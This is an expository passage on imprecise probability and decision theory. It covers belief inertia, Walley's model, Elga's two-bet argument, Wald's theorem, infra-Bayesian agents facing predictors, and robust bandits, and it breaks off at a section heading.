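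Philosophers call the failure to learn belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, examines it for a coin whose bias could be anything. A convenient family of priors over the bias, the beta distributions, has two parameters, α and β, that work like imaginary earlier heads and tails. After *y* heads in *n* real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

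$$\frac{\alpha+y}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

A prior equivalent to having seen 900,000 heads and 100,000 tails starts with a 0.9 chance of heads, and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses lower it only to 0.8996. A set containing every prior includes some that the same tosses would change even less. After any record of tosses, every number strictly between 0 and 1 is still the chance of heads on the next toss under some prior in the set, so the range of chances never shrinks.

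Joyce accepts this, arguing that if you know nothing about the coin, you also know nothing about how its record should change your mind. For those who want to learn, he suggested keeping only priors that rule out no range of biases and whose starting probability lies within some narrower interval, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough, because for any record and any number inside the starting interval, there is a prior that meets both conditions but responds so little to evidence that its probability after the record is that number.

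Vallinder thinks the problem extends far beyond coins. Joyce uses sets because a belief should not go beyond the evidence, so a person's set should contain every distribution compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, the set contains nearly all distributions, and almost every belief starts with a range of 0 to 1. She can exclude the stubborn priors, but since she has no evidence against them, she would be making the kind of choice for which Joyce criticises the Bayesian with one prior. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, likewise objects that a range of 0 to 1 prevents inductive learning in certain cases, and concludes that having no evidence doesn't require such a range.

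### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, limits how stubborn a prior can be. With two outcomes, it contains all the beta priors whose imaginary tosses add up to a fixed number *s*, however they divide between heads and tails. After *y* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads next time lies between

$$\frac{y}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{y+s}{n+s}.$$

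Before any tosses, this range is 0 to 1. With *s* = 2, seven heads in ten tosses narrow it to between 7/12 and 9/12, and 700 heads in 1,000 narrow it to between about 0.699 and 0.701. So an agent can start with no opinion about the next toss and still learn, as long as she chooses a value of *s*, which sets how quickly she learns.

The limit on *s* is essential, because limiting only the ratio of α to β is not enough for learning. Vallinder suggests a set in which neither is more than *m* times the other, and says it allows learning. But with *m* = 3, a prior in this set can have three million imaginary heads and one million imaginary tails, and by his theorem, the whole range from 1/4 to 3/4 then remains.

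In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs, and that sets of priors are less affected than single priors by irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem. Walley's model has this advantage. Suppose someone draws ten marbles from an urn, with replacement, and seven are black. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the proportions of black and non-black marbles puts the chance that the next marble is black at 8/12. If she starts instead with a uniform prior over the proportions of eleven colours, including black, the chance is 8/21. Walley's model gives a range of 7/12 to 9/12 in both cases.

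The range depends on *s*. With *s* = 1 it would be 7/11 to 8/11, and with *s* = 10 it would be 7/20 to 17/20. The range also doesn't show how well the agent knows the coin's bias. A standard 95% confidence interval for the bias after seven heads in ten is much wider, from about 0.35 to 0.93. Each prior in Walley's set averages over the possible biases, and the range measures only how much these averages differ. An agent who applies maxmin to the range guards against a bad choice of prior, but hardly at all against the ten tosses being unrepresentative.

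## Elga's two bets: the argument that probabilities should be precise

The bettor with two coins lost five cents because she had uncovered one of them. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on which someone with a range of probabilities can lose out without learning anything, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities.

### The case for a range

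Elga begins with an example that supports the view he opposes. A stranger in the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to appeal to, when judging how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. If you had instead watched thousands of tosses of a coin that landed heads 83% of the time, you would have statistics to rely on. You have almost no evidence on whether an even number of people were born in 1984, but 50% is still clearly about right.

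Levi, Walley and Joyce all held that evidence like the stranger's bag is too thin to justify a single number, so someone who adopts 54% claims more than she knows. A better computer would not help her, because nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 53%. They thought she should have a range instead, such as 10% to 80%. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, adds a reason not to fall back on 50%. Even if someone chose 50% for rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day, because it is halfway between 0 and 100%, she would have no obvious number for rain at both 11.50 and midday, which is presumably less likely.

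A Bayesian can answer that people can adopt a precise probability without claiming to know the right number. Elga allows that two rational people might look into the same bag and adopt different probabilities, as long as each is precise. Defenders of ranges also have to choose endpoints, and the evidence doesn't favor 10% and 80% over 12% and 77%. Some philosophers reply that the range should have vague boundaries, but the maxmin rule needs definite ones.

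### Two bets and a sure five dollars

Let H be a proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow", and suppose that an agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. A bookmaker offers her bet A, waits for her answer, and then offers bet B. She knows from the start that both offers are coming and that her opinion about H won't change in between.

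| Plan | If H | If not H | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 | +$12.50 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Accept neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If H has probability *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. A is at its worst when *p* is 0.8, and B when *p* is 0.1. If she applies maxmin to each bet separately, she refuses both, because each has a negative worst case. She therefore gains nothing, although accepting both would have earned her $5 whether or not it rained.

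This can't happen to someone with a single probability. She accepts A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if *p* is above 0.4, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. Elga's argument is then:

1. A perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
2. If perfectly rational agents could have imprecise probabilities, there would be an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
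3. Every rule that forbids refusing both bets is unacceptable for some other reason.
4. Therefore, perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

He supports the third premise by going through the candidates, so it fails if he has missed a good one.

### The rules Elga rejects

The first premise rules out E-admissibility and similar permissive rules. Refusing A is best if *p* is 0.8 and refusing B is best if *p* is 0.1, so these rules allow the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered. Levi accepted this consequence, as he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for two different decisions.

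Under the midpoint rule, the agent replaces her range of probabilities with its midpoint, 45%, and accepts both bets. Elga objects that she must then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If her evidence is too thin for a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin for that price. He also claimed that followers of this rule bet just as if they had precise probabilities. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdrew that claim after the philosopher Sarah Moss found a counterexample. The rule can differ from having precise probabilities when, for instance, someone has no idea which of three horses will win. Her midpoint is 50% for each horse, but the probabilities of three outcomes that exclude one another can't add up to 150%.

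Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities. After she refuses A, her range would be only 60% to 80%, so she would accept B. Elga objects that someone unsure about rain would then become confident of it by putting on a poncho, or confident of dry weather by putting on a suede jacket, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

The remaining proposals link the agent's choices without changing her beliefs. Under one, an agent who refuses A must also plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. Under the other, each refusal is rational by itself but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers both with the case of Sally, who has a wide range of probabilities for rain and cares only about money. He compares a case where she is offered B after refusing A with one where B is the only bet she is ever offered. Her beliefs and the money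 at stake are the same in both cases, so he concludes that she can't be required to accept B in one and free to refuse it in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, he thinks a rule against breaking them gives her no reason to accept B.

### Whether refusing both is irrational

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without meeting them. Elga's first premise is also open to challenge. He admits that he has no argument for it beyond asking readers to imagine a person who refuses both bets.

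The premise doesn't follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another is better whatever happens. As Chandler points out, the agent never chooses between "both" and "neither". She decides about A first and B later, and neither decision alone is a choice between a sure $5 and a sure $0. Still, she could foresee that accepting both would earn her $5, and anyone who calls her rational has to explain why losing it doesn't matter. Mahtani thinks no technical notion of rationality is needed here, because refusing both would just be stupid.

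Moss defends some people who refuse both bets. In her examples, the agent changes her mind between the bets, usually after much time and thought. For example, someone might turn down a job in law because she doubts she would enjoy it, then turn down one in medicine a year later because she has come to think she would have enjoyed law. Neither refusal need be irrational. Mahtani accepts this but replies that it doesn't cover the original bets, because they come in quick succession and people don't agonise over whether it will rain tomorrow.

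### Looking ahead

Elga first listed maxmin among the rules that permit refusing both bets. This was a mistake because he applied the rule to each bet separately, even though the agent knows that both are coming. Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out the mistake, and Elga corrected it in 2012.

She can instead reason backwards from the second bet. If she has accepted A, accepting B gives her a sure $5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst case of −$5, so she will accept. If she has refused A, accepting B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it gives her $0, so she will refuse. Her first decision is therefore between $5 and $0, and she accepts A and then B. Sally's case is no objection to this, because a maxmin agent who has refused A treats B exactly as she would if it were the only offer. She treats B differently after accepting A, but then she holds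 a bet that B would offset.

This reasoning requires her to predict her own choices. Chandler weakens the first premise so that it applies only to an agent who knows her own set of probabilities, is sure that she will choose rationally later, expects no change in her opinion about H, and will remember what she did. Maxmin always satisfies this version, as he proves, but E-admissibility and maximality do not. Suppose the agent expects to accept B half the time, whatever she does about A. If *p* is 0.8, refusing A is worth $5 on average and accepting it is worth nothing, so she may refuse A. When B arrives, she may refuse that too, because *p* might be 0.1. The two bets therefore count against the rules that Levi and Walley favoured, but not against maxmin.

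Elga agrees that maxmin escapes his argument, but responds that the rule has other problems. For example, it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid information, as the bettor with two coins would. This is a reason to doubt maxmin, but it is separate from the argument about two bets.

### A rule that works, then a harder puzzle

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to defend the permissive approach while accepting all of Elga's demands. An acceptable rule must forbid refusing both bets, must not make the agent choose exactly as someone with a precise probability would, and must treat Sally the same way in both of her situations. Sud notices that the last demand only prevents past choices from affecting present ones, so an agent may still take her future choices into account.

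Under Sud's rule, called Forward Looking, the agent considers which whole sequences of choices would be best under at least one distribution in her set. If some first step guarantees that she will complete such a sequence whatever she chooses later, she must not take a step that lacks this guarantee. Accepting A provides the guarantee, because "A only" is best if *p* is low and "both" is best if *p* is near a half. Refusing A does not, because she might then refuse B too, and refusing both is never best. So she must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B. Sud proves that the rule also works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same proposition, provided the agent knows the series in advance.

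He then describes a game show in which this strategy fails. Michael has no idea whether a proposition *q* is true, so his range is 0 to 100%. Michael chooses one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6, and collects the total. The payoffs are listed below in dollars, first if *q* is true and then if it is false.

| First choice | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
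| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

At the second stage, Door 4 is best if *q* is true, Door 5 if it is false, and Door 6 if the chances are even, so he may choose any of them. But whether or not *q* is true, Door 1 or Door 3 followed by Door 5 pays less than Door 2 followed by Door 6, and Door 2 followed by Door 4 pays less than Door 1 followed by Door 6. Any first choice can therefore lead to a pair that is sure to pay less than another he could have chosen. Sud concludes that his own rule covers a limited range of cases and that the harder puzzle repairs Elga's argument. However, a maxmin player who looks ahead avoids these inferior pairs by taking Door 3 and then Door 6, which guarantees him $9.

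### Unstable betting

Mahtani objects to looking ahead itself. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on a certain day years from now. You would gladly pay one cent for it and would never pay 99 cents, but at 45 cents you waver. You might accept at ten o'clock and, if the bookmaker lost your slip and asked again, refuse five minutes later. Mahtani considers this instability typical of imprecise probabilities. If the ticket instead paid $1 when a fair coin landed heads, you would waver only at 50 cents.

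An agent who wavers can't predict her own choices, so she can't reason backwards from bet B. Mahtani therefore strengthens the challenge by asking for a rule that allows unstable betting but still makes it irrational to refuse both bets. Maxmin with foresight doesn't allow unstable betting, because the agent must follow the rule exactly and know that she will. The midpoint rule doesn't allow it either. Only the proposals about plans and sequences remain, and their defenders still have to answer the case of Sally.

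Mahtani does not think this vindicates Elga. If rational people have precise probabilities and bet accordingly, everyone who wavers over the ticket is irrational. It would not help Elga to say that they merely fall short of an ideal, because refusing both bets is foolish by everyday standards, and an ideal that nobody meets doesn't explain why ordinary people, who waver all the time, would still not refuse both.

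The demand for instability is the weak point of the stronger challenge. A maxmin agent with a range of 10% to 80% never wavers, yet she doesn't behave like anyone with a precise probability. If she can only buy a $1 ticket on H, she pays at most 10 cents, and if she can only sell one, she demands at least 80. The gap between these prices shows that her probability is imprecise. Mahtani calls instability typical rather than necessary, and allows that someone might settle every doubtful bet by a fixed policy. A maxmin agent does this. But she has two exact prices, so part of Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule applies to her too.

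### Commitments

In July 2026, Grilo (2026) recommended the argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. He wanted to resist the claim, which relies on imprecise probabilities, that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

Michael St Jules replied that people often do well to make commitments they will later want to break. His example was Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is expert at reading faces will take the hitchhiker to town only if he honestly intends to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker would rather keep the money, but the driver would have left him in the desert if he were the kind of person who would keep it. St Jules argued that if the hitchhiker may bind himself, so may Sally. Grilo answered that the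 hitchhiker simply has a better chance of survival the more firmly he commits himself. When St Jules asked why Sally couldn't care about having picked the worse sequence, or regret it, Grilo replied that it would be very counterintuitive for this to matter to her for reasons unrelated to money.

A commitment does prevent the loss, since an agent who refuses A and is bound to accept B can't end up with neither bet. The hitchhiker's case shows that commitments can be beneficial, but that alone doesn't give Sally a reason to keep hers. The driver rewards the hitchhiker for his commitment, whereas nobody rewards Sally for hers, and by the time she faces B she has nothing to gain from having made it.

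St Jules also proposed a solution without commitment, close to Forward Looking: accept A at the start, because this rules out ending up with neither bet. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to leave the agent free to refuse A. St Jules replied that they leave her free when A is the only offer, but needn't when she knows that B will follow. That seems right. But accepting A isn't better in every case, since she loses $10 if H is true and she later refuses B. His solution therefore also assumes that she should set aside the comparisons that favour neither option and decide by the rest. This rule wouldn't make any first choice safe in Michael's game show.

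### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorems, proved in the 1940s, give a more general argument for single priors. In the simplest version, there are finitely many possible states of the world and the agent can randomise between plans. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under these conditions, every undominated plan maximises expected utility under some prior, so a plan that is best under no prior is dominated.

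The proof is easiest to picture with two states. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are its utility if H is true and its utility if H is false. Randomising between plans fills in the space between the points, making a convex shape. An undominated plan lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape with none of the shape beyond it. The slope of that line gives the odds of H under the matching prior. For the two bets, "A only" is best when *p* is at most 0.4, "both" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "B only" from 0.6 upwards. "Neither" is a corner at the lower left, away from that edge, so it is best for no *p*.

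The grower who could split her field is another example. Splitting was worth 66.5 if it rained and 16.5 if it didn't, and it was not the best plan at any probability of rain. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the hardy crop and the thirsty one is worth, on average, 67.5 if it rains and 17.5 if it doesn't, which is 1 more than splitting in either case.

The theorem assumes that the agent can list the states, that her choice doesn't affect which state is actual, and that she values a gamble within a state at its expected utility. With infinitely many states or plans, it needs further technical conditions, and some undominated plans are then best only under a limit of priors. The theorem compares complete plans, chosen before anything happens. Someone who decides step by step can end up with a dominated plan even though each choice followed her rule. The bettor with two coins did so by refusing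 the bet whichever way the fair coin had landed.

So the theorem gives her a good reason to choose her policy as a whole, but not to believe the prior that matches it. When a maxmin agent expects both of Elga's bets, she accepts both, like someone whose *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is the only offer, she refuses it, like someone whose *p* is at least 0.6. If B is the only offer, she refuses it, like someone whose *p* is at most 0.4. No single prior matches all three choices, yet none of them is dominated in its own problem. If she had to choose one policy for a whole series of such problems, an undominated policy would match a single prior. But she could use maxmin to find that policy and still think that her evidence leaves *p* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

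Elga's argument also has a gap where it moves from choices to beliefs. According to Sud, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argues that a precise probability commits a person to seeing certain bets as fair, so a foolish combination of bets can expose a contradiction in her beliefs. Someone with a range from 10% to 80% may not consider any price for a bet on H fair. Refusing both bets would then be a bad choice, but it wouldn't show that her beliefs about H are contradictory.

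## Betting against a predictor: when the true environment is outside the agent's hypotheses

Wald's theorem assumes that an agent can list every state the world might be in, and that the agent's choice doesn't affect which state the world is in. The first assumption is doubtful for an agent much smaller than its environment, and the second can mislead an agent whose choices someone else can predict. Infra-Bayesianism is mainly concerned with such agents.

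### Realizability and misspecified priors

Each of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses fully describes how an unknown environment might behave. Realizability holds if the true environment is among these hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions will approach the true probabilities, but only for what happens under the policy she follows. Like the conservation group that always patrols, she may stay wrong forever about what would happen if she acted differently.

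If the prior gives the true environment no weight, it is misspecified and the theorem doesn't apply. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with an observer who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, she uses Laplace's rule of succession to put the chance of heads on the next toss at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, her prediction converges to it. But if heads and tails alternate, she misses the pattern and her prediction converges to 1/2, the fixed bias that best describes the sequence.

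The rule does worse if the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on.

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next | Tosses in that run for which the rule favours the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads | 5 |
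| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads | 21 |

The prediction keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, however much data the agent sees. Each run is twice as long as the last, and the prediction favours the wrong side for about a third of each run. Overall, it favours the right side on about two-thirds of tosses, so it is no worse than guessing.

This particular failure is easy to repair if the observer has thought of the doubling pattern in advance, even if she considers it very unlikely. Suppose she had given the pattern a prior weight of one in a million and the rest to coins of fixed bias. After 31 tosses she would be more than 99.9% sure of the pattern.

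An agent cannot always include the true environment among its hypotheses, because it has to compute with them. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that each hypothesis must therefore be less complex to compute than the agent, so the agent is too complex to be part of its own hypothesis space. Since every hypothesis is simple, a Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to the world being simple. Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief" and said it was false.

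A machine can defeat Laplace's rule by running the rule and showing tails whenever it favours heads, and heads otherwise. The machine's output alternates between heads and tails, and the rule is wrong every time it favours a side. A similar machine can defeat any prediction rule that a computer can run, using only slightly more computing power than the rule. Adding the machine to the list of hypotheses changes the rule, but a new machine can then defeat the new rule.

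The same difficulty arises when the environment contains the agent, as it does for a program running on a physical computer, or other agents that model it. An agent that uses a description of itself to predict what it is going to do can then do the opposite. Storing such a description is possible, since programs can print their own source code. Kosoy mentioned a construction called reflective oracles that lets agents include each other among their hypotheses, but the agents have to agree in advance on which oracle to use.

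### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

Gelb uses a bet to show how a misspecified prior can lead to losses. The bet involves two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. A predictor called Omega chooses one of the questions to ask. The bettor can say yes, say no, or refuse to bet. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both true answers and can predict what the bettor would say to each question.

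Bob has a single prior and makes no allowance for how Omega chooses. Whichever question he hears, he gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so a bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and he accepts. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is safe only if he would have been right on both, which has a probability of 1/4. On average he therefore earns

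$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-\$0.475.$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Bob's loss isn't strictly guaranteed, because he wins one round in four, but he loses on average and is almost sure to lose money over a hundred rounds.

Ingrid also thinks the four combinations of answers are equally likely, but her credal set contains every distribution consistent with this, no matter how Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. If she plans to say yes to both questions, her set includes a distribution in which Omega asks B when only A is true and A when only B is true. Her expected payoff under it is −$0.475. Any other way of answering both questions has the same worst case, and planning to answer only one of them is slightly worse, at −$0.50. Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution, so she refuses under maxmin.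 If Omega is choosing at random, refusing costs her five cents a round.

### The assumption that costs Bob his money

Bob would still lose if he stopped believing that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers. Suppose he suspects that Omega expects him to say yes to everything and picks a question he would get wrong if it can, choosing at random when it makes no difference. When he hears question A, he puts the chance that the answer is yes at only 1/4. He says no and expects to gain 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1 = $0.575. But Omega has foreseen this too, so Bob again loses an average of $0.475.

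Any single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice gives at least one answer to the question asked a probability of at least 1/2. Bob then expects to gain at least $0.05 by betting on that answer, so he always accepts a bet, much as someone with a precise probability always accepts one of Elga's two bets. His mistake is to hold that distribution fixed while he compares his possible answers, even though the question he is asked depends on how he would answer.

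Bob can avoid losing money with an ordinary view of cause and effect, although Gelb concludes that he would need an odd one. Bob's habits of answering existed before Omega chose a question, and they cause both Omega's prediction and Bob's answer. He can still believe that his bet doesn't affect the truth about A or B. He only has to judge each complete plan by the questions Omega would ask someone with that plan. Every plan that includes a bet then loses on average, so he refuses to bet.

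| Bettor | What the best bet seems to be worth | Choice | Average result against Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who thinks Omega chooses at random | +$0.05 | Bets | −$0.475 |
| Bob, who thinks Omega expects him to say yes | +$0.575 | Says no | −$0.475 |
| A Bayesian who judges whole plans by Omega's response | −$0.475 | Refuses | $0 |
| Ingrid | −$0.475 | Refuses | $0 |

A Bayesian whose prior includes the predictor in this way therefore avoids the losses, and he doesn't need to be sure that Omega is a predictor. If he gives that hypothesis weight *w* and otherwise thinks Omega chooses at random, a bet is worth 0.05 − 0.525*w*, so he refuses whenever *w* is above about 0.095. He also doesn't need to simulate Omega, because "it asks a question I would get wrong, if there is one" is a short description.

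However, it is not a standard hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from rewards. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, such hypotheses give the agent's next observation in terms of its past actions and observations, so they can't directly represent something that predicts the agent. Ingrid's set avoids this restriction because maxmin finds the worst distribution for each plan. The minimum therefore changes with her plan, just as Omega's question does.

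*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) analyses a similar bet in which the buyer knows all the rules. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who follows causal decision theory counts only what his choice would cause, and it cannot change what is already in the boxes. He must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, so he expects that box to earn him at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. He buys it and loses $0.25 on average. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory treats his choice as evidence about the prediction, so he concludes that whichever box he takes is probably empty and buys neither. Both buyers have single probability distributions and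 know about the predictor, so knowing about it does not by itself prevent the loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention maxmin over a set of distributions as another way to avoid the loss, since the set can include, for each box, a distribution under which that box is probably empty. But leaving the prediction open doesn't produce the same choices as evidential decision theory in every problem. In Newcomb's problem, one box visibly holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take the closed box alone. If the credal set allows any prediction, taking the closed box alone guarantees nothing and taking both guarantees $1,000, so a maxmin agent takes both and probably finds the closed box empty. Kosoy addresses this by assuming that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility. A false prediction can then never be the worst case,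 so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the closed box. She acknowledged on AXRP that the method fails for some versions of the problem in which both boxes are transparent.

Ingrid's refusal also depends on Omega being able to predict her. If she can let a fair coin choose her answer after she hears the question, Raiffa's hedge gives her a worst case of +$0.05, and under maxmin she should bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out at first by assuming that the seller can predict any coin the buyer has. They then consider a seller who removes the money from both boxes if he sees the buyer toss a coin.

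### Describing only part of the world

The bet illustrates how a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In Kosoy's example, someone thinks that every second bit in an endless sequence is 0 and has no view about the others. A credal set represents this as the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to those zeros. The hypothesis would still be true even if the remaining bits came from a process that no computer can reproduce.

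A single distribution has to assign probabilities to the other bits too, and these can lead an agent to abandon a correct belief. Suppose that every third bit is 0 and all the rest are 1. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses. The first correctly predicts every third bit but treats the rest as tosses of a fair coin. The second correctly predicts the rest but treats every third bit as a coin toss. Each group of three bits has a probability of 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so after ten groups the evidence favours the second by 1,024 to 1. She now puts the chance that the next third bit is 0 at about a half, although it has been 0 every time. She could add a hypothesis that combines the two correct halves, but not if the rest of the sequence were too complex to describe. The credal set in which every third bit is 0 loses no support, whatever the other bits are.

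An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many such partial hypotheses, with a prior over them. If hypothesis *i* has the credal set *K<sub>i</sub>* and weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, she values a plan π at

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in K_i}E_P[u(\pi)].$$

She is thus a Bayesian about which hypothesis holds and a maxmin agent within each one. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's main motivation was to guarantee good performance in general environments. This guarantee requires only that the true environment lie in one of her sets. The part on robust bandits covers what she can then learn.

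### Whether partial hypotheses are easier to find

This still assumes that the world has properties that are both simple enough to compute and strong enough to be useful, which a sceptic can doubt. To guarantee that a delivery robot reaches its destination, a hypothesis must rule out everything that could stop it. "Cars keep to the speed limit" is easy to state, but it allows a car to swerve onto the pavement, and "the pavement is clear" allows the pavement to collapse. A hypothesis with an acceptable worst case may need as much detail as a full description of the world, which would be too complex to compute.

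The agent would need much less detail to limit the total probability of these failures, but it would then need evidence for the limit. The requirement on partial hypotheses is still weaker than realizability, because a complete description of the world would also have to cover everything that doesn't matter to the robot. How much weaker it is in practice is an open question. We can't answer it from the bet or the sequences of bits, because both examples were constructed so that the useful property is simple.

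A reader of Gelb's article questioned why a learner must be able to simulate its environment. In the reader's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no lines between them. No known method computes either number quickly for every large graph. But a learner who can choose the graphs can identify the function by submitting just one, with *n* > 1 points all joined to each other. If the answer is *n*, the function is the first one, and if it is 1, the function is the second.

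Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a learner can rarely learn a class of hypotheses that it can't evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could in practice specify a class that is efficiently learnable and contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement, not a theorem. But even in the example, the learner knows which function is correct and still can't predict its value for a large, complicated graph. An agent that has to act on predictions would need an approximation that takes less computation, so it would again be working with an incomplete description.

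### Unavoidable disaster

An agent that guards against the worst case also has to decide what to do about disasters it can't prevent. Suppose a gambler can play one of two machines, worth 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale where death is worth 0. A meteor might kill her first, and her credal set allows any probability of this from 0 to 1. Both machines then have a lower expectation of 0, so maxmin gives her no reason to prefer the better one.

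An infra-Bayesian gambler treats the meteor as a separate hypothesis with its own weight. If she gives 95% to the machines working normally and 5% to "anything could happen", the better machine is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and the other 0.38. The second hypothesis adds 0 to both values, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Neither would a hypothesis that gave her the same high payoff whatever she did.

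The disaster hypothesis affects her comparison of actions only if those actions change how the disaster turns out, and then only in proportion to its weight. Suppose she can spend the day working, which is worth 1 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is, or saying goodbye to her family, which is worth 0.2 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. If the probability of a meteor can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 for working and 0.1 for goodbyes, so a maxmin agent spends every day on goodbyes. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5%, working is worth 0.95 and goodbyes 0.195, so she works. She would choose goodbyes only if the weight were above about 89%.

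How much is at stake in the disaster also matters. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 5% can reverse a choice only when the options differ by less than about 0.053 under the other hypothesis. Without such bounds, a very small weight could be enough. Suppose one hypothesis has a hidden enemy that can do as much harm as the available fuel allows. Burning all the fuel then improves the worst case, and the agent will do so if the possible harm is large enough. A Bayesian who gives a small probability to a vast harm faces the same problem.

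The answer also depends on the 5% weight. Combining the two hypotheses at 95% and 5% gives the same values as a single credal set in which the probability of a meteor ranges from 0 to 0.05. The gambler can choose sensibly because she has put an upper limit on the probability of disaster, and she needs grounds for that limit. Good statistics on meteors would provide them. Without such statistics, she has to justify the 5% as a Bayesian has to justify a prior, or accept a worst case that gives her no guidance.

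## Robust bandits: learning which set of probabilities is true

Robust bandits are a simple setting for studying whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn which of her partial hypotheses is true. A bandit is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the agent doesn't know at first. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) replaced each option's payoff distribution with a credal set, and later papers renamed this setting a robust bandit.

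### The game and its benchmark

Each hypothesis in a robust bandit gives every option a credal set of outcomes. The agent knows the list of hypotheses and the reward for each outcome, but not which hypothesis is true. Every round has four steps:

1. The agent picks an option.
2. Nature picks any distribution in that option's true credal set.
3. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution, and the agent sees it.
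4. The agent collects the reward.

Nature's choice of probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the option the agent has just picked. Nature can choose differently in every round, but the probabilities must always come from the true credal sets. These sets stay the same throughout the game, so the agent can learn about them.

Someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not nature's plans, could pick the option with the highest lower expectation. Let *V*\* be this lower expectation. The agent's regret over *T* rounds is then

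$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is her reward in round *t*. The aim is to find a method whose regret grows more slowly than *T*, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever nature does. If regret grows like √*T*, a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret, so the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

### Two roads and two hypotheses

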